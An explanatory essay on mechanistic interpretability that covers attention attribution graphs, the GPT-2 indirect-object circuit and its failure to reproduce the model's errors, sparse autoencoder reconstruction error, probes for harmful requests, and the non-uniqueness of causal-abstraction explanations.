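Their solution, published four months after the original graphs, starts from the formula for an attention score. Before a standard attention head turns its scores into weights, the score for reading from position k while processing position q is

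score = x_qᵀ W x_k

Here x_q and x_k are the activations at the two positions, and W is a matrix computed from the head's weights. If a sparse autoencoder splits each set of activations into features, the score becomes a sum with one term for every pair of features, plus terms for a constant and for the autoencoder's errors. Suppose a feature at position q has a strength of 2, a feature at position k has a strength of 3, and W gives the pair an interaction of 0.5. The pair then adds 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 to the score. Researchers can rank the pairs to see what made the head read from that position. They also calculate how much each head contributed to each connection in the graph to find which heads to examine.

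On the Aunt Sally prompt, the relevant heads responded to names in general and, separately, to names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers suppressed the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature in the part of these heads that scores the first "Sally", the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead.

On the multiple-choice question, the heads responded to a "correct answer" feature at option B. The researchers supported this account by suppressing the feature at B and adding it at another option. The new graph explains one more step than the old one. But because error nodes hid the inputs from other words, the researchers could not trace how the model had worked out which option was correct, which is the step that a person relying on the answer would most want to check.

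Kamath and colleagues also used the method to correct a wrong guess about the model's algorithm. They had expected the model to judge whether a banana is yellow by recalling the fruit's colour and comparing it with the colour in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this. One group of heads responded when the colour and the fruit fitted together, and another when they clashed. The same heads helped the model judge whether 18 + 5 = 23, again without clear evidence that it first worked out the sum. A user who reasonably assumes that the model did the calculation before confirming the sum may therefore be wrong.

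Some parts of attention remain unexplained. A head divides its attention among the positions in a text, so the reasons for a low score at one word can matter as much as the reasons for a high score at another. Researchers still have to look for the low scores by hand. Kamath and colleagues also set aside the effect of word order, which would matter if the text named two aunts. They had to give up transcoders for this work, so a connection through an MLP layer may hold only for the prompt they studied. They don't give a new estimate of the share of prompts that the improved graphs explain.

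*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Tassis and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that looks for the signals that cause an attention head to attend from one word to another. The method needs only one pass through the model and no replacement model, but the circuits it finds are still specific to a prompt.

### Knowing one run and knowing the algorithm

Even a graph with no gaps would describe only what the model did on one prompt. In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, the philosopher Kathleen Creel (2020) explains why this knowledge is limited. She distinguishes knowing which algorithm a program carries out, knowing how its code carries out that algorithm, and knowing how the program ran on a particular occasion, with particular data and hardware. A person can know one of these things without knowing the others.

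Suppose a payroll program deducts 20% from income up to £50,000 and 40% from anything above that. A record of its calculation for a £30,000 salary shows it multiplying 30,000 by 0.2 to get £6,000. An accountant could check every step of this record and still not know what the program would deduct from a salary of £80,000.

An attribution graph resembles the record of the calculation. It can be very useful after something has gone wrong, and Creel argues that each kind of transparency makes it easier to detect results a system's designers did not intend. But people usually decide whether to rely on a system before they know every input it will receive. To judge whether the system's algorithm suits the situation (test 3 for process knowledge), they need the rule that covers those inputs.

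Collecting more graphs does not automatically produce that rule, because the same part of a network can play different roles on different prompts. One of the "Texas" features on the Dallas prompt responds to law and government in Texas. Its link to law hardly mattered for naming the state capital, but Lindsey and colleagues point out that it could matter a great deal on another prompt. Kamath and colleagues name each attention head after its role on the prompt being studied, and don't expect it to play only that role elsewhere.

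Researchers can use experiments to extend an account beyond one run. For example, when they swapped "Texas" for "California" on the Dallas prompt, they showed that the model's method for finding a capital worked for at least one other state. Alternatively, they can study a whole task from the start and propose a single circuit for all prompts of that type.

### The indirect object circuit

The best-known circuit of this kind performs indirect object identification. One prompt reads "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to". The next word should be "Sara", the indirect object, because Courtney is giving the bone. Every prompt mentions two people and then repeats one of the names, and the correct answer is the name that appears only once.

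In 2023, Kevin Wang and colleagues published a circuit for this task in GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI with 144 attention heads. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, describe the circuit, which consists of 26 heads, each at a particular position in the sentence. It works roughly like this:

1. Nine heads detect the repetition. Two of them act at the word after the first "Courtney", and the other seven act at the second "Courtney".
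2. Four "S-inhibition" heads at the end of the sentence use this information to steer later heads away from the repeated name. The S stands for subject.
3. Three "name mover" heads then read from the remaining name, "Sara", and make it more likely as the next word. Eight backup heads can do the same job if researchers disable the main three.
4. Two "negative name mover" heads push in the opposite direction, making the name they read from less likely.

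The main procedure is to find the repeated name, ignore it and write the other one. Following it gives the right answer on every prompt of this type, but GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name on 884 of 100,000 test prompts.

### Explaining the model's mistakes

Zhang and colleagues tested whether circuits reproduce the model's mistakes. They compared the circuit's choice with the model's choice rather than with the correct answer, and measured how often the two agreed, separately for prompts the model got right and prompts it got wrong. The circuit agreed on an error only if it gave the same wrong answer as the model.

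One study tested the published circuit and circuits from three automated search methods. The main comparison used mean ablation, which replaces the activity of everything outside the circuit with its average on similar sentences containing three different names. The circuits matched the model's output on 97.3% to 99.5% of the prompts it got right, but on only 11.4% to 41.7% of its errors. The published circuit reproduced 15.2% of the errors, although its faithfulness score was 0.956, where 1 means that it matches the full model.

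The high score is possible because it depends on the correct name's average lead over the wrong one across all the prompts. Suppose a model puts the correct name 3 points ahead on 99 prompts and 1 point behind on the hundredth, for an average lead of 2.96. A circuit that puts the correct name 3 points ahead on every prompt has almost the same average, but it does not reproduce the model's only error.

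The automated searches scored circuits on how closely their output matched the model's over the entire vocabulary, even on prompts where the model was wrong. But errors were rare and had little effect on the search. When Zhang and colleagues repeated one of the searches, giving errors half the total weight, the circuit's agreement with the model rose from 9.3% to 37.0% on prompts the model got wrong and fell from 98.7% to 91.0% on prompts it got right.

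Rarity can't be the whole explanation, because a similar gap appeared where errors were common. Gemma 2, a Google model with two billion parameters, gave wrong answers to 38.4% of the science questions in one search set. On new questions, a circuit with 1% of Gemma's connections reproduced 80.3% of the model's correct choices but only 54.4% of its errors.

A less troubling explanation for the lower agreement on errors is that models tend to make mistakes when they are unsure. If the model only slightly prefers one answer, a small difference between circuit and model can reverse the choice, whether it was right or wrong. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared errors with correct answers on which the model was equally confident, and several of the gaps in agreement shrank. For one circuit in Llama 3.1, a Meta model, agreement was 80.0% on all correct answers but only 46.7% on the matched ones,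 below the 54.9% on errors. That circuit was bad at reproducing close decisions in general.

Confidence does not explain the result for indirect objects, however. After matching for confidence, the published circuit still agreed with 94.9% of correct answers and 14.8% of errors. The size of the gap also depends on the ablation method. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the missing activity with values from another sentence rather than an average, the same circuit reproduced 40.6% of the errors, but its agreement on correct answers fell to 91.2%. In a small model that completes Python documentation, one automatically discovered circuit reproduced errors slightly better than correct answers. Researchers therefore can't assume that a circuit accounts for a model's mistakes, although some do.

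### What the published circuit left out

Zhang and colleagues then tried to repair the published circuit. They searched 3,574 combinations of heads and positions outside it and added back the 63 that most helped to reproduce the model's errors without losing many correct answers. They tested the result on 26,000 new prompts, 225 of which the model got wrong. The circuit's agreement with the model rose from 14.2% to 75.1% on the prompts the model got wrong, and fell from 99.3% to 98.9% on those it got right. Random additions of similar structure reached at most 41.3% agreement on errors. Biasing the original circuit towards the repeated name reached only 20.4%, so the added heads did more than make mistakes more frequent.

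The added heads also showed that the object changing hands influences the circuit's answer, which the original procedure doesn't mention. The researchers replaced what the added heads read from words such as "bone" with what they would have read from "snack". This restored the correct name on 107 of the 137 prompts where the extended circuit had newly reproduced the model's errors. Holding the output of the S-inhibition heads fixed removed 68 of those corrections. Information about the object was evidently changing how the circuit suppressed the repeated name, although Zhang and colleagues don't know which property of the object matters.

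Another route involved heads in the first layer, which changed how the model represented the correct name and made later heads less likely to retrieve it. This route alone was enough to reproduce 35 of the 137 errors.

The original circuit resembles Creel's description of a climate model, which can appear to follow a simple algorithm while also depending on kludges, local fixes that programmers added to make it work. Creel argues that these fixes can change which algorithm the model actually carries out. Nobody deliberately added the bone's influence to GPT-2, but an account that omits it makes the model's algorithm look simpler than it is.

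For someone deciding when to rely on the model, the missing influence matters more than the small number of errors suggests. The model picks the correct name on 25,775 of the 26,000 test prompts, so assuming that it always does would predict its choice 99.1% of the time but explain none of the 225 failures. The published circuit agrees with the model on about 98.6% of all the prompts and the extended circuit on about 98.7%, so both have lower overall agreement than that assumption, which includes no mechanism.

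A model's record shows how often it succeeds, and knowing its process should also give some idea of when it will fail. On the same test set, the published circuit picked the wrong name about 200 times, but the model was wrong on only 32 of those prompts, or about 16%. The extended circuit picked the wrong name about 445 times, and the model was wrong on 169 of those prompts, or 38%. It predicts failure far better than the published circuit, but most of its warnings are still false alarms, and it misses a quarter of the model's errors.

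Researchers can reproduce a model's error with a circuit without understanding what causes it. Zhang and colleagues regard reproducing errors as a necessary but not sufficient test of a circuit. Users can't watch for the kind of object that misleads GPT-2 until someone has identified it.

### Whether large networks can be compressed

Repairing the circuit added 63 parts to the original 26, mainly to account for fewer than 1% of the prompts in a task with two possible answers. If every behaviour of a large model needs this many additions, a reasonably complete account may be too long for anyone to follow.

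Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott claimed in 2025 that systems like neural networks resist compression. People can follow an explanation of a network only if it is far shorter than the network itself. If the network's behaviour results from a very large number of small influences, any short explanation must leave most of them out. The omitted influences may hardly matter on typical prompts, where many influences point the same way, but they can determine what the network does on unusual ones. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's hypothesis that networks contain explanations could still be true.

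Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, provide some evidence about how small an account of a model's prediction could be. They studied ten models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on thousands of short passages. For each passage, they looked for small sets of connections that nearly reproduced the model's prediction. About a thousandth of the connections were enough to recover the most likely next word. About a hundredth recovered 40% to 60% of the probability that the model had spread over possible next words. Recovering more required roughly ten times as many connections.

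Even the smallest of these sets is large for a person to examine. In a model with 32 layers and 32 attention heads per layer, an input of 100 tokens gives about 5 million connections, so a thousandth of them is about 5,000. Kervadec and colleagues also found that predictions required more connections when the model was uncertain or the next word was rare. If uncertain predictions are also the most likely to be wrong, a short explanation will tend to be least accurate for the predictions that users most need explained.

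A circuit with many connections can still have a short explanation. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied had 512 neurons in one layer, yet its method of adding numbers on a circle can be described in four steps. Many connections may do the same job or follow the same rule. Kervadec and colleagues found that much of the smallest set of connections they found was the same from one passage to the next. In one model, a fifth of the components supplied about 80% of the connections. Their search was also approximate, so smaller sets may exist.

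Researchers who expect better tools to explain more of a model's behaviour can cite progress on attention. In March 2025, nobody could read from an attribution graph why Claude had attended to "Sally", but by the end of July Kamath and colleagues could. Some of the model's apparent complexity had come from the limits of the method. But the tools also have to keep up with the models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* warns that the "interpretability gap", the difference between what models can do and what people understand about how they do it, may widen as models grow.

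An experiment could produce evidence against either side. Researchers would write an explanation of a model's behaviour on a broad type of work, with a strict length limit, such as what a specialist could read in a day. Other people would then use only the explanation to predict the model's answers to a random sample of real prompts that the writers had never seen. The researchers would report how well the predictions matched the model's answers, separately for its successes and its errors, as Zhang and colleagues recommend for circuits. They would repeat the experiment as tools improved and models grew.

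If people could predict most of the errors that larger and larger models make on some type of task from explanations of the same length, the claim that these models are hard to compress into short explanations would be false for that type of task. The claim would become much more credible if each gain in predicting errors required an explanation several times as long, even with new tools. It would still not be certain, because failing to find a short explanation doesn't prove that none exists.

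## What reconstruction error leaves out

When researchers use a sparse autoencoder or a transcoder to turn a model's activations into features, the features never add up to exactly what the model computed, so researchers lose some of the model's activity before they start to explain it. The missing part might be noise that needs no explanation, or it might contain steps in the model's reasoning that no feature describes.

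### How a sparse autoencoder divides an activation

Let x be the list of activations at one point in a network. A sparse autoencoder rewrites it as

x = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + b + ε

Each d is the direction of one feature, each f is that feature's strength on the current input, b is a constant, and ε is the reconstruction error. The autoencoder has far more features than x has entries, but nearly all the strengths are zero on any one input.

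Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, give the general form of what training minimises:

‖x − x̂‖² + S(f)

Here x̂ is the reconstruction, which is everything in the first formula except ε. The first term is the squared size of the error, and S is a penalty for using many features. In one common design, S is the number of active features times a constant λ. Another design has no penalty and keeps only the k strongest features on each input.

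The penalty can put real information into the error. Suppose an activation combines three concepts, in directions at right angles to each other, with strengths of 5, 2 and 0.5, and λ is 1. Including the weakest concept would reduce the squared error by 0.25 but increase the penalty by 1, so the autoencoder gets a lower loss by leaving it out. It keeps the concept with a strength of 2, because dropping it would add 4 to the squared error. The weakest concept ends up in ε, even though the model represents it in the same way as the other two.

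A smaller λ would bring it back. But if λ is too small, the autoencoder can reproduce the activations almost perfectly by using so many features at once that the list is no easier to read than the original neurons. Researchers therefore accept some error to get a list that people can follow.

### Three measures of the error

*Unexplained variance* is the squared size of the error divided by the variance of the activations across inputs. If it is 10%, the features reproduce 90% of the variation. It counts error equally in every direction, whether or not later layers use that direction.

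The *rise in loss* depends on what later layers do. Researchers replace x with x̂, run the rest of the model, and measure how much worse its predictions become. A language model's loss on a word is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave that word. If the probability falls from 50% to 40%, the loss rises from 0.69 to 0.92.

Researchers sometimes report the share of the loss that the reconstruction recovers, compared with deleting the activations. This can make the reconstruction look better than it is, because deletion raises the loss so much. Suppose a model's average loss is 3.0 normally, 10.0 after deletion and 3.35 with the reconstruction. The reconstruction recovers 95% of the loss, yet the probability of the right word has typically fallen by about 30%.

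*Next-token agreement* is how often the model's most likely next word stays the same after the substitution. It doesn't always track the rise in loss. A fall from 90% to 60% in the probability of the top word raises the loss by 0.41 without changing the prediction. If the top two words have probabilities of 45% and 40%, a much smaller disturbance can reverse their order.

### Replacing a whole stack of layers

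Ameisen and colleagues reported the first and third kinds of measure for the transcoders behind Anthropic's attribution graphs. Their largest transcoder for an 18-layer test model has 10 million features, of which an average of 88 are active on each token, and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the error was 21.7%, even though the transcoder had three times as many features and an average of 235 active on each token.

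The replacement model used the 18-layer model's transcoder in place of every MLP layer at once, and it matched the original on half of the prompts tested. The prompts were short passages chosen at random from a public dataset, kept only if the original model predicted the next token correctly with less than 80% confidence. The confidence limit removed predictions that a rough copy would probably also get right, so agreement on ordinary text should be higher. But the filter also removed every prompt on which the original was wrong, so the result does not show whether the replacement makes the same mistakes.

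Goodfire, an interpretability company, trained the same type of transcoder on GPT-2 small. In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, it reports a token accuracy of 59% with 79 active features and calls this consistent with Anthropic's results. Goodfire's and Anthropic's percentages are directly comparable only if the prompts were equally difficult.

An error of about a tenth in each layer can spoil half of the predictions because errors accumulate. If each of 17 layers independently kept 95% of a signal, about 42% (0.95¹⁷) would survive all of them. A real transformer is more complicated than this chain because each layer adds its output to a running total, and later layers may correct or magnify an error. Another problem is that the transcoder learned from the original model's activations, but in the full replacement its later layers receive activations that its earlier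 layers have distorted.

### Error nodes

The error nodes in Ameisen and colleagues' corrected copy make it match the original model exactly on a single prompt. Each node adds back, as a constant, the difference between the original output and the transcoder's output at one layer and position. The copy would match even if the transcoder produced only zeros, because the error nodes would supply the whole output. An exact match therefore doesn't show that researchers have explained much of the computation.

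The attribution graph has arrows from each error node to later features and the output, because researchers can calculate what the error contributed to them. It has no arrows into the error nodes and no labels for them, so the graph doesn't show which words in the prompt produced an error or what the error represents.

An error node can determine the answer even when the error is tiny. Suppose a model answers "yes" when a certain score is positive and "no" when it is negative. The features raise the score by 2.0 and the error lowers it by 2.5, so the total is −0.5 and the model answers "no". Someone looking only at the features would predict "yes". If the whole activation has a length of 50 and the error has a length of 2.5, all of it in the direction that affects this score, the error makes up 2.5²/50², or 0.25%, of the squared length. The features reproduce nearly all of the activation,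 but most of what they reproduce doesn't affect this answer.

In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a disguised request for malicious software. Nearly all the graph's nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace how the model had recognised the request. They say this may not be surprising, because the prompt was unlike typical text and the transcoder was likely to reproduce the model's activity poorly. But a developer who wants to know whether a refusal is reliable especially needs explanations for unusual prompts. On prompts like this one, the account cannot pass test 3, which is whether the algorithm fits the situation.

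Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of a graph depends on errors. The *replacement score* is the share of the influence on the output that starts from the words of the prompt rather than from error nodes. The *completeness score* gives partial credit when features account for most of the input to an important node. On one prompt, which the model completes with "telephone", the scores were 0.61 and 0.80. With a separate transcoder for each layer, they were 0.37 and 0.78.

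These scores fall when researchers prune the graph to make it readable, because the nodes they remove count as errors. On a prompt that asks for an acronym, the completeness score was 0.87 for a graph with 236 nodes, 0.70 for the standard graph with 55, and 0.58 for one with 27. The standard graph therefore leaves out both what the transcoder failed to reconstruct and what the researchers pruned.

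A complete graph could still mislead someone who misread its features. Ameisen and colleagues say another major source of error is the gap between the labels people give features and what those features represent. When they studied addition, they first thought one feature represented sums ending in 5, but it actually responded to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. They caught the mistake because they could check the feature on every two-digit sum. Researchers can't check a feature such as "harmful request" on every possible input.

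### Early studies of the remainder

In a 2024 study of autoencoders for GPT-4, Leo Gao's team found that reconstruction error shrinks as autoencoders grow but is on course to level off above zero, according to Engels and colleagues. This suggests that the error includes more than features the autoencoder had no room to learn, since a large enough autoencoder would learn all of those. The team speculated that some of the remaining error has a denser structure than a short list of features can capture.

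In *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological*, a post from the same year, Wes Gurnee replaced a model's activation either with its reconstruction or with a random point at the same distance from the original. The reconstruction disturbed the model's predictions about 2 to 4.5 times as much as the random point did. This seemed to show that autoencoders lose information that is unusually important for the model's predictions.

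Later experiments weakened that conclusion. Engels and colleagues describe two follow-up studies that replaced the random direction with the difference between two real activations, and the effect disappeared. A model may be insensitive to directions in which its activations rarely vary, so comparing against random errors may have made the autoencoder's errors look unusually harmful in Gurnee's test. A reader of Gurnee's post suggested another explanation, that the autoencoder finds the right features but gets their strengths slightly wrong. Small errors along directions the model uses could do more damage than larger errors along directions that have little effect on its output.

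Engels and colleagues tried to find out what the error contains. They recorded about 247,000 activations from each of several models and looked for a matrix B such that Bx came as close as possible to ε. This splits the error into two parts:

ε = Bx + r

The first part of the error is what a fixed linear formula, B, can predict from the activation. For example, if an autoencoder has no feature for legal language, the error will contain the legal-language direction whenever the activation does, so B can predict it. The second part, r, is the remainder, which no such formula can predict.

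The error has a good deal of structure. The linear formula explained between 15% and 72% of its variation, depending on the autoencoder, and a similar formula explained 70% to 95% of the variation in the error's size. Larger and smaller autoencoders also had high error on mostly the same passages.

As autoencoders grew, r stayed about the same size in the middle layers the researchers studied, provided the number of active features stayed fixed. Only the linear part shrank, so it probably contained the missing features. When the researchers trained new autoencoders on each part, those trained on r had larger errors and produced less interpretable features. But r still contributed to the rise in loss in proportion to its size.

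Choosing better feature strengths for each input reduced r very slightly. Predicting r from the outputs of autoencoders on earlier layers reduced it more, which suggests that features elsewhere in the model can express some of it.

### Whether a smaller error means better features

Newer autoencoders reproduce activations more accurately with the same number of active features, but it is less clear that this makes them more useful. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post accompanying a 2025 study, warns that reconstruction error may be a poor guide to performance on the tasks people care about.

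*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, a 2026 machine-learning conference paper, compares autoencoders for trained language models with autoencoders for models whose weights are random. In many settings, the two kinds of autoencoder had similar reconstruction errors and similar scores for how easily software could describe their features. A random network has learned nothing, so a good score on these measures can't establish that an autoencoder has found the concepts a trained network learned.

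An autoencoder can also reach a low error well before its features stabilize. *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2026) describes autoencoders for a small transformer that adds modulo 113, the task whose algorithm Nanda and colleagues recovered. The error stopped improving by the 20th pass through the data, but the similarity between features from different training runs kept rising for more than 1,000 passes and levelled off at 0.73, where 1 means identical directions. Stopping training when the error levelled off would have left features that another run would not reproduce.

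### DeepMind's test on harmful requests

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team wanted a more practical test than reconstruction error. In 2025, they asked whether autoencoder features could help recognise prompts in which a user wants to do harm. They examined layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, a Google chat model with nine billion parameters.

They used 4,046 prompts for training and 1,014 similar prompts for validation. A third set of 3,850 prompts came from different sources and included harmful requests disguised in new ways and harmless prompts that looked harmful. This set mattered most because a safety monitor has to work on prompts unlike those its developers collected.

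One classifier was an ordinary linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of all the activations. The others could use only a few of the autoencoder's features. Smith and colleagues expected these to do better on the unfamiliar prompts. If features correspond to real concepts, a probe limited to a few of them should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in the training data.

They found the opposite. They scored each probe by the chance that it would rank a randomly chosen harmful prompt above a randomly chosen harmless one (AUROC). The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training and validation sets and 0.999 on the unfamiliar set. Probes that used one feature couldn't fit the training set. Probes that used about 20 features fitted it and did well on the validation set, but they did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar set. Training the autoencoder further on conversations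 closed only about half of that gap.

Smith and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's whole reconstruction, without limiting the number of features, so the probe had access to everything except the reconstruction error, ε. Its score was only 0.0018 lower than the ordinary probe's on prompts like those in training, but 0.048 lower on unfamiliar prompts. The chance of ranking a pair of unfamiliar prompts wrongly therefore rose from about 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 20. With the further-trained autoencoder, the difference on unfamiliar prompts was still 0.039. Testing only on familiar prompts would have made the error seem negligible.

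Smith and colleagues think the autoencoder discards relevant information, but they list other possible reasons why its features perform poorly. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect autoencoder would not help much. The autoencoder may have learned the right concepts imprecisely or missed some of them. It may also represent accidental patterns just as clearly as the real ones, so that limiting a probe to a few features gives it no advantage. They guess that several of these are true.

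The features did help the team find a flaw in its data. Only the harmless collection contained questions, so a feature that responds to question marks was among those that best separated the harmful prompts from the harmless ones. The team corrected this before the comparison, so the linear probe benefited too. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that simpler methods can find such flaws about as well. In its experiments, autoencoder probes did not consistently beat ordinary ones, even under difficult conditions.

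Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, found a similar weakness in steering a model's output, where even simple methods outperformed sparse autoencoders. Smith and colleagues cite this and other negative results as part of why their team gave autoencoder research a lower priority. They still expect autoencoders to be useful for exploring unexplained behaviour, and say it is extremely hard to tell which flaws are fundamental and which are fixable.

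### Noise or missing computation

The probe experiment shows that information about harmful intent was easier to recover from the full activation than from the reconstruction. It does not show that Gemma uses the lost information, so this result alone can't rule out that the error is harmless noise.

The rise in loss measures the effect on the model's own predictions, but mistakes that the autoencoder adds can also cause it. Suppose an autoencoder wrongly assigns a "French" feature a strength of 2 on an English sentence. The error will contain the same direction with a strength of −2, which cancels the mistake. Putting the reconstruction into the model without the error could damage its predictions, even though the original model had no hidden computation about French. The published abstract of *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* proposes that some of the error is "introduced"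 in this way.

There is also some evidence that features express certain computations badly. Goodfire tested its transcoder on sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which GPT-2 small should complete with a later year. Earlier researchers had found neurons that favour years after the starting year across a wide range of inputs. Several of Goodfire's features seemed narrower, and one affected the prediction only when the starting year ended in 11. The transcoder may be splitting a general rule into special cases, although Goodfire chose the features using a single prompt and thinks more prompts might produce a cleaner circuit.

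A list of single directions could be an equally poor fit for the circles that some networks use to represent numbers. An angle varies continuously, so an autoencoder might need many features, each covering a small arc, and whatever fell between them would add to the reconstruction error.

Ameisen and colleagues also find that they often have to set a feature to a negative multiple of its normal strength, rather than to zero, to change the model's answer. They suspect that their interventions capture only part of the mechanism, even when they have identified the feature's role correctly. The rest could be in other features or in the reconstruction error.

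Reconstruction error is unlikely to be all harmless noise, since some of it is predictable and probably consists of missing features. There is much less evidence that the error contains computation no feature could express. Engels and colleagues found a part of the error that larger autoencoders did not reduce, but they did not show that this part carries out any particular step in the model's reasoning.

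Researchers could test whether the error is noise or information the model uses by moving errors between prompts. They would choose pairs of prompts that have similar features but lead the model to different answers. They would then run the model on the first prompt, keep its features, and replace its error with the error from the second. For comparison, they would repeat the run with an error of the same size from an unrelated prompt. If the error is noise, the second prompt's error should not raise the probability of the second prompt's answer more than the unrelated error does. If it consistently does, the error carries information that the model uses to choose its answer.

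That result would not show whether features could ever express the information. To find out, researchers would remove from the error whatever they could explain by correcting the strengths of existing features or adding features from a larger autoencoder, then repeat the swap. If the effect disappeared, the original autoencoder was too small or inaccurate. If the effect persisted as autoencoders grew, the model would be using something that a list of features does not capture, and explaining its answer would require a different kind of description.

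## Whether the explanation matches the computation the network uses

An explanation that accounts for every answer a network gives, with no reconstruction error, might still describe a procedure the network doesn't follow, because different procedures can produce the same answers. Under Ayonrinde and Jaburi's standard of explanatory faithfulness, researchers therefore compare the intermediate steps as well as the outputs. But a network's intermediate steps are lists of numbers, while an algorithm's are facts such as "the two names match", so researchers have to translate between them. Several translations may work equally well, and a flexible enough translation can make the wrong algorithm fit the network.

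### Causal abstraction

Many researchers use a formal standard called *causal abstraction*. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if the network's states can be mapped to the algorithm's variables so that changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect on the answer as changing the corresponding activity in the network.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, study a task that shows how this works. A network receives four items and has to decide whether

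(x₁ = x₂) = (x₃ = x₄)

The answer is yes if both pairs match or if neither does. If the items were colours instead of the lists of numbers used in the experiment, the answer for red, red, blue, green would be no, because only the first pair matches.

One algorithm for this task uses two intermediate variables. It sets v₁ to whether the first pair matches and v₂ to whether the second pair matches, then answers yes if v₁ and v₂ are equal. Another algorithm works out v₁ and does everything else in a single step. The two algorithms agree on every input, so outputs alone can't show which one a network uses. Researchers can look for v₂ with an intervention:

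1. They choose a part of one layer's activations that might represent v₂.
2. They run the network on red, red, blue, green, and then on pink, grey, blue, blue, where only the second pair matches.
3. They copy the chosen part from the second run into the first and let the network finish.
4. They compare its answer with the algorithm's. With v₁ still set to "match" and v₂ changed to "match", the algorithm answers yes.

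The network outputs "no" for both original inputs, so a "yes" after the swap is evidence that the copied part carried v₂ without v₁. *Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of such swaps in which the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction.

A variable may be spread over many neurons, so researchers often apply a reversible function φ, the *alignment map*, to the activations before the swap. They exchange some of the resulting numbers, then convert back to activations with φ⁻¹. The simplest φ changes nothing, a linear φ rotates the activations, and a more flexible φ can itself be a neural network. Researchers usually train φ so that the swaps produce the outputs the algorithm predicts, so a high score could reflect what φ has learned as well as what the network does.

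### Thousands of explanations for one small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether only one explanation can meet the standards of mechanistic interpretability. They borrowed the term *identifiability* from statistics, where a model is identifiable if the data could have come from only one setting of its parameters.

Researchers trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR can be computed as "at least one input is 1, but not both" or as "the first is 1 and the second is not, or the other way round". The network was small enough for them to check every possible circuit.

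Researchers found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. They then tried to assign a logic gate, such as AND or OR, to each neuron in a circuit. A set of assignments was consistent if applying the gates to logical values gave the same result as running the neurons and then converting their activations to logical values. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 consistent sets, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

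Researchers can interpret the same neuron as different logic gates. Suppose its activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when only one of them is 1, and 2 when both are. The neuron is an OR gate if researchers count any activation above 0.5 as "on", and an AND gate if they set the threshold at 1.5. Each choice limits how they can label later neurons, but many combinations of labels remain possible.

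Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and searching the network for each. They found 159 mappings with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm. Causal abstraction therefore did not show which algorithm the network used, even though it is a stricter test than matching outputs.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings from 8 to 3,700. These medians leave out networks for which the search found nothing. None of the networks had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but not to one.

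Méloux and colleagues could not search a large network in this way, but they trained one to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few small layers. Language models are very different from these networks. They also process far more varied inputs, so a wrong explanation has many more chances to fail than it does on the four possible inputs to XOR. The researchers accept that the problem might not arise in larger models, but argue that anyone who believes this has to show why.

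The totals also overstate the problem for process knowledge. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different neurons. The location matters to a researcher who wants to edit the network, but as test 1 uses the term, an algorithm doesn't depend on where the network carries it out. The more serious result is that two different algorithms passed the same causal test.

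### Mappings that fit any algorithm

Sutter and colleagues proved that, with no limit on the alignment map and a few further assumptions, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves it. Two of these further assumptions explain most of the result. One is that different inputs always produce different activations in every layer, so a layer's activations identify the input. The other is that each layer has some pattern of activations that leads to each possible answer.

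Under these assumptions, a flexible map can act as a lookup table. It can identify the inputs that the swapped parts came from, find the answer the algorithm would give, and return activations that make the network output that answer. The network's outputs under these interventions then match the algorithm's perfectly, even if the network never computed the algorithm's variables. Similarly, a codebook as long as a message can "decode" the message into any other text.

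The theorem proves only that such a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues tested whether training could find one. They used language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters and the indirect object task, in which a model has to name the person who receives something. Their algorithm had one variable, which recorded whether the two names appeared in the order A, B, A or A, B, B. With a neural network as the map, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% on models with random weights, which could not do the task.

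A researcher who saw only that score would conclude that an untrained model had an algorithm for identifying indirect objects. But the map failed when the test prompts contained names absent from its training data. It had apparently memorised how to get the right answers for particular names, and testing it on new prompts with familiar names did not expose this.

Flexible maps did not fit every algorithm. On the colour-matching task, Sutter and colleagues tried an algorithm that copies the first item and then computes the answer in one step. No map they trained did much better than 50%, which is about chance. They think their maps were too small. If so, what a map can fit also depends on how powerful it is.

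One reply is to restrict the map, usually by requiring it to be linear. In the largest language model, a linear map came close to a perfect score only after training, and its score rose roughly as the model learned the task, as one would expect of a good measure. Linear maps also have some theoretical appeal because each layer begins by taking weighted sums of its inputs, so a later layer can easily use information stored along a direction.

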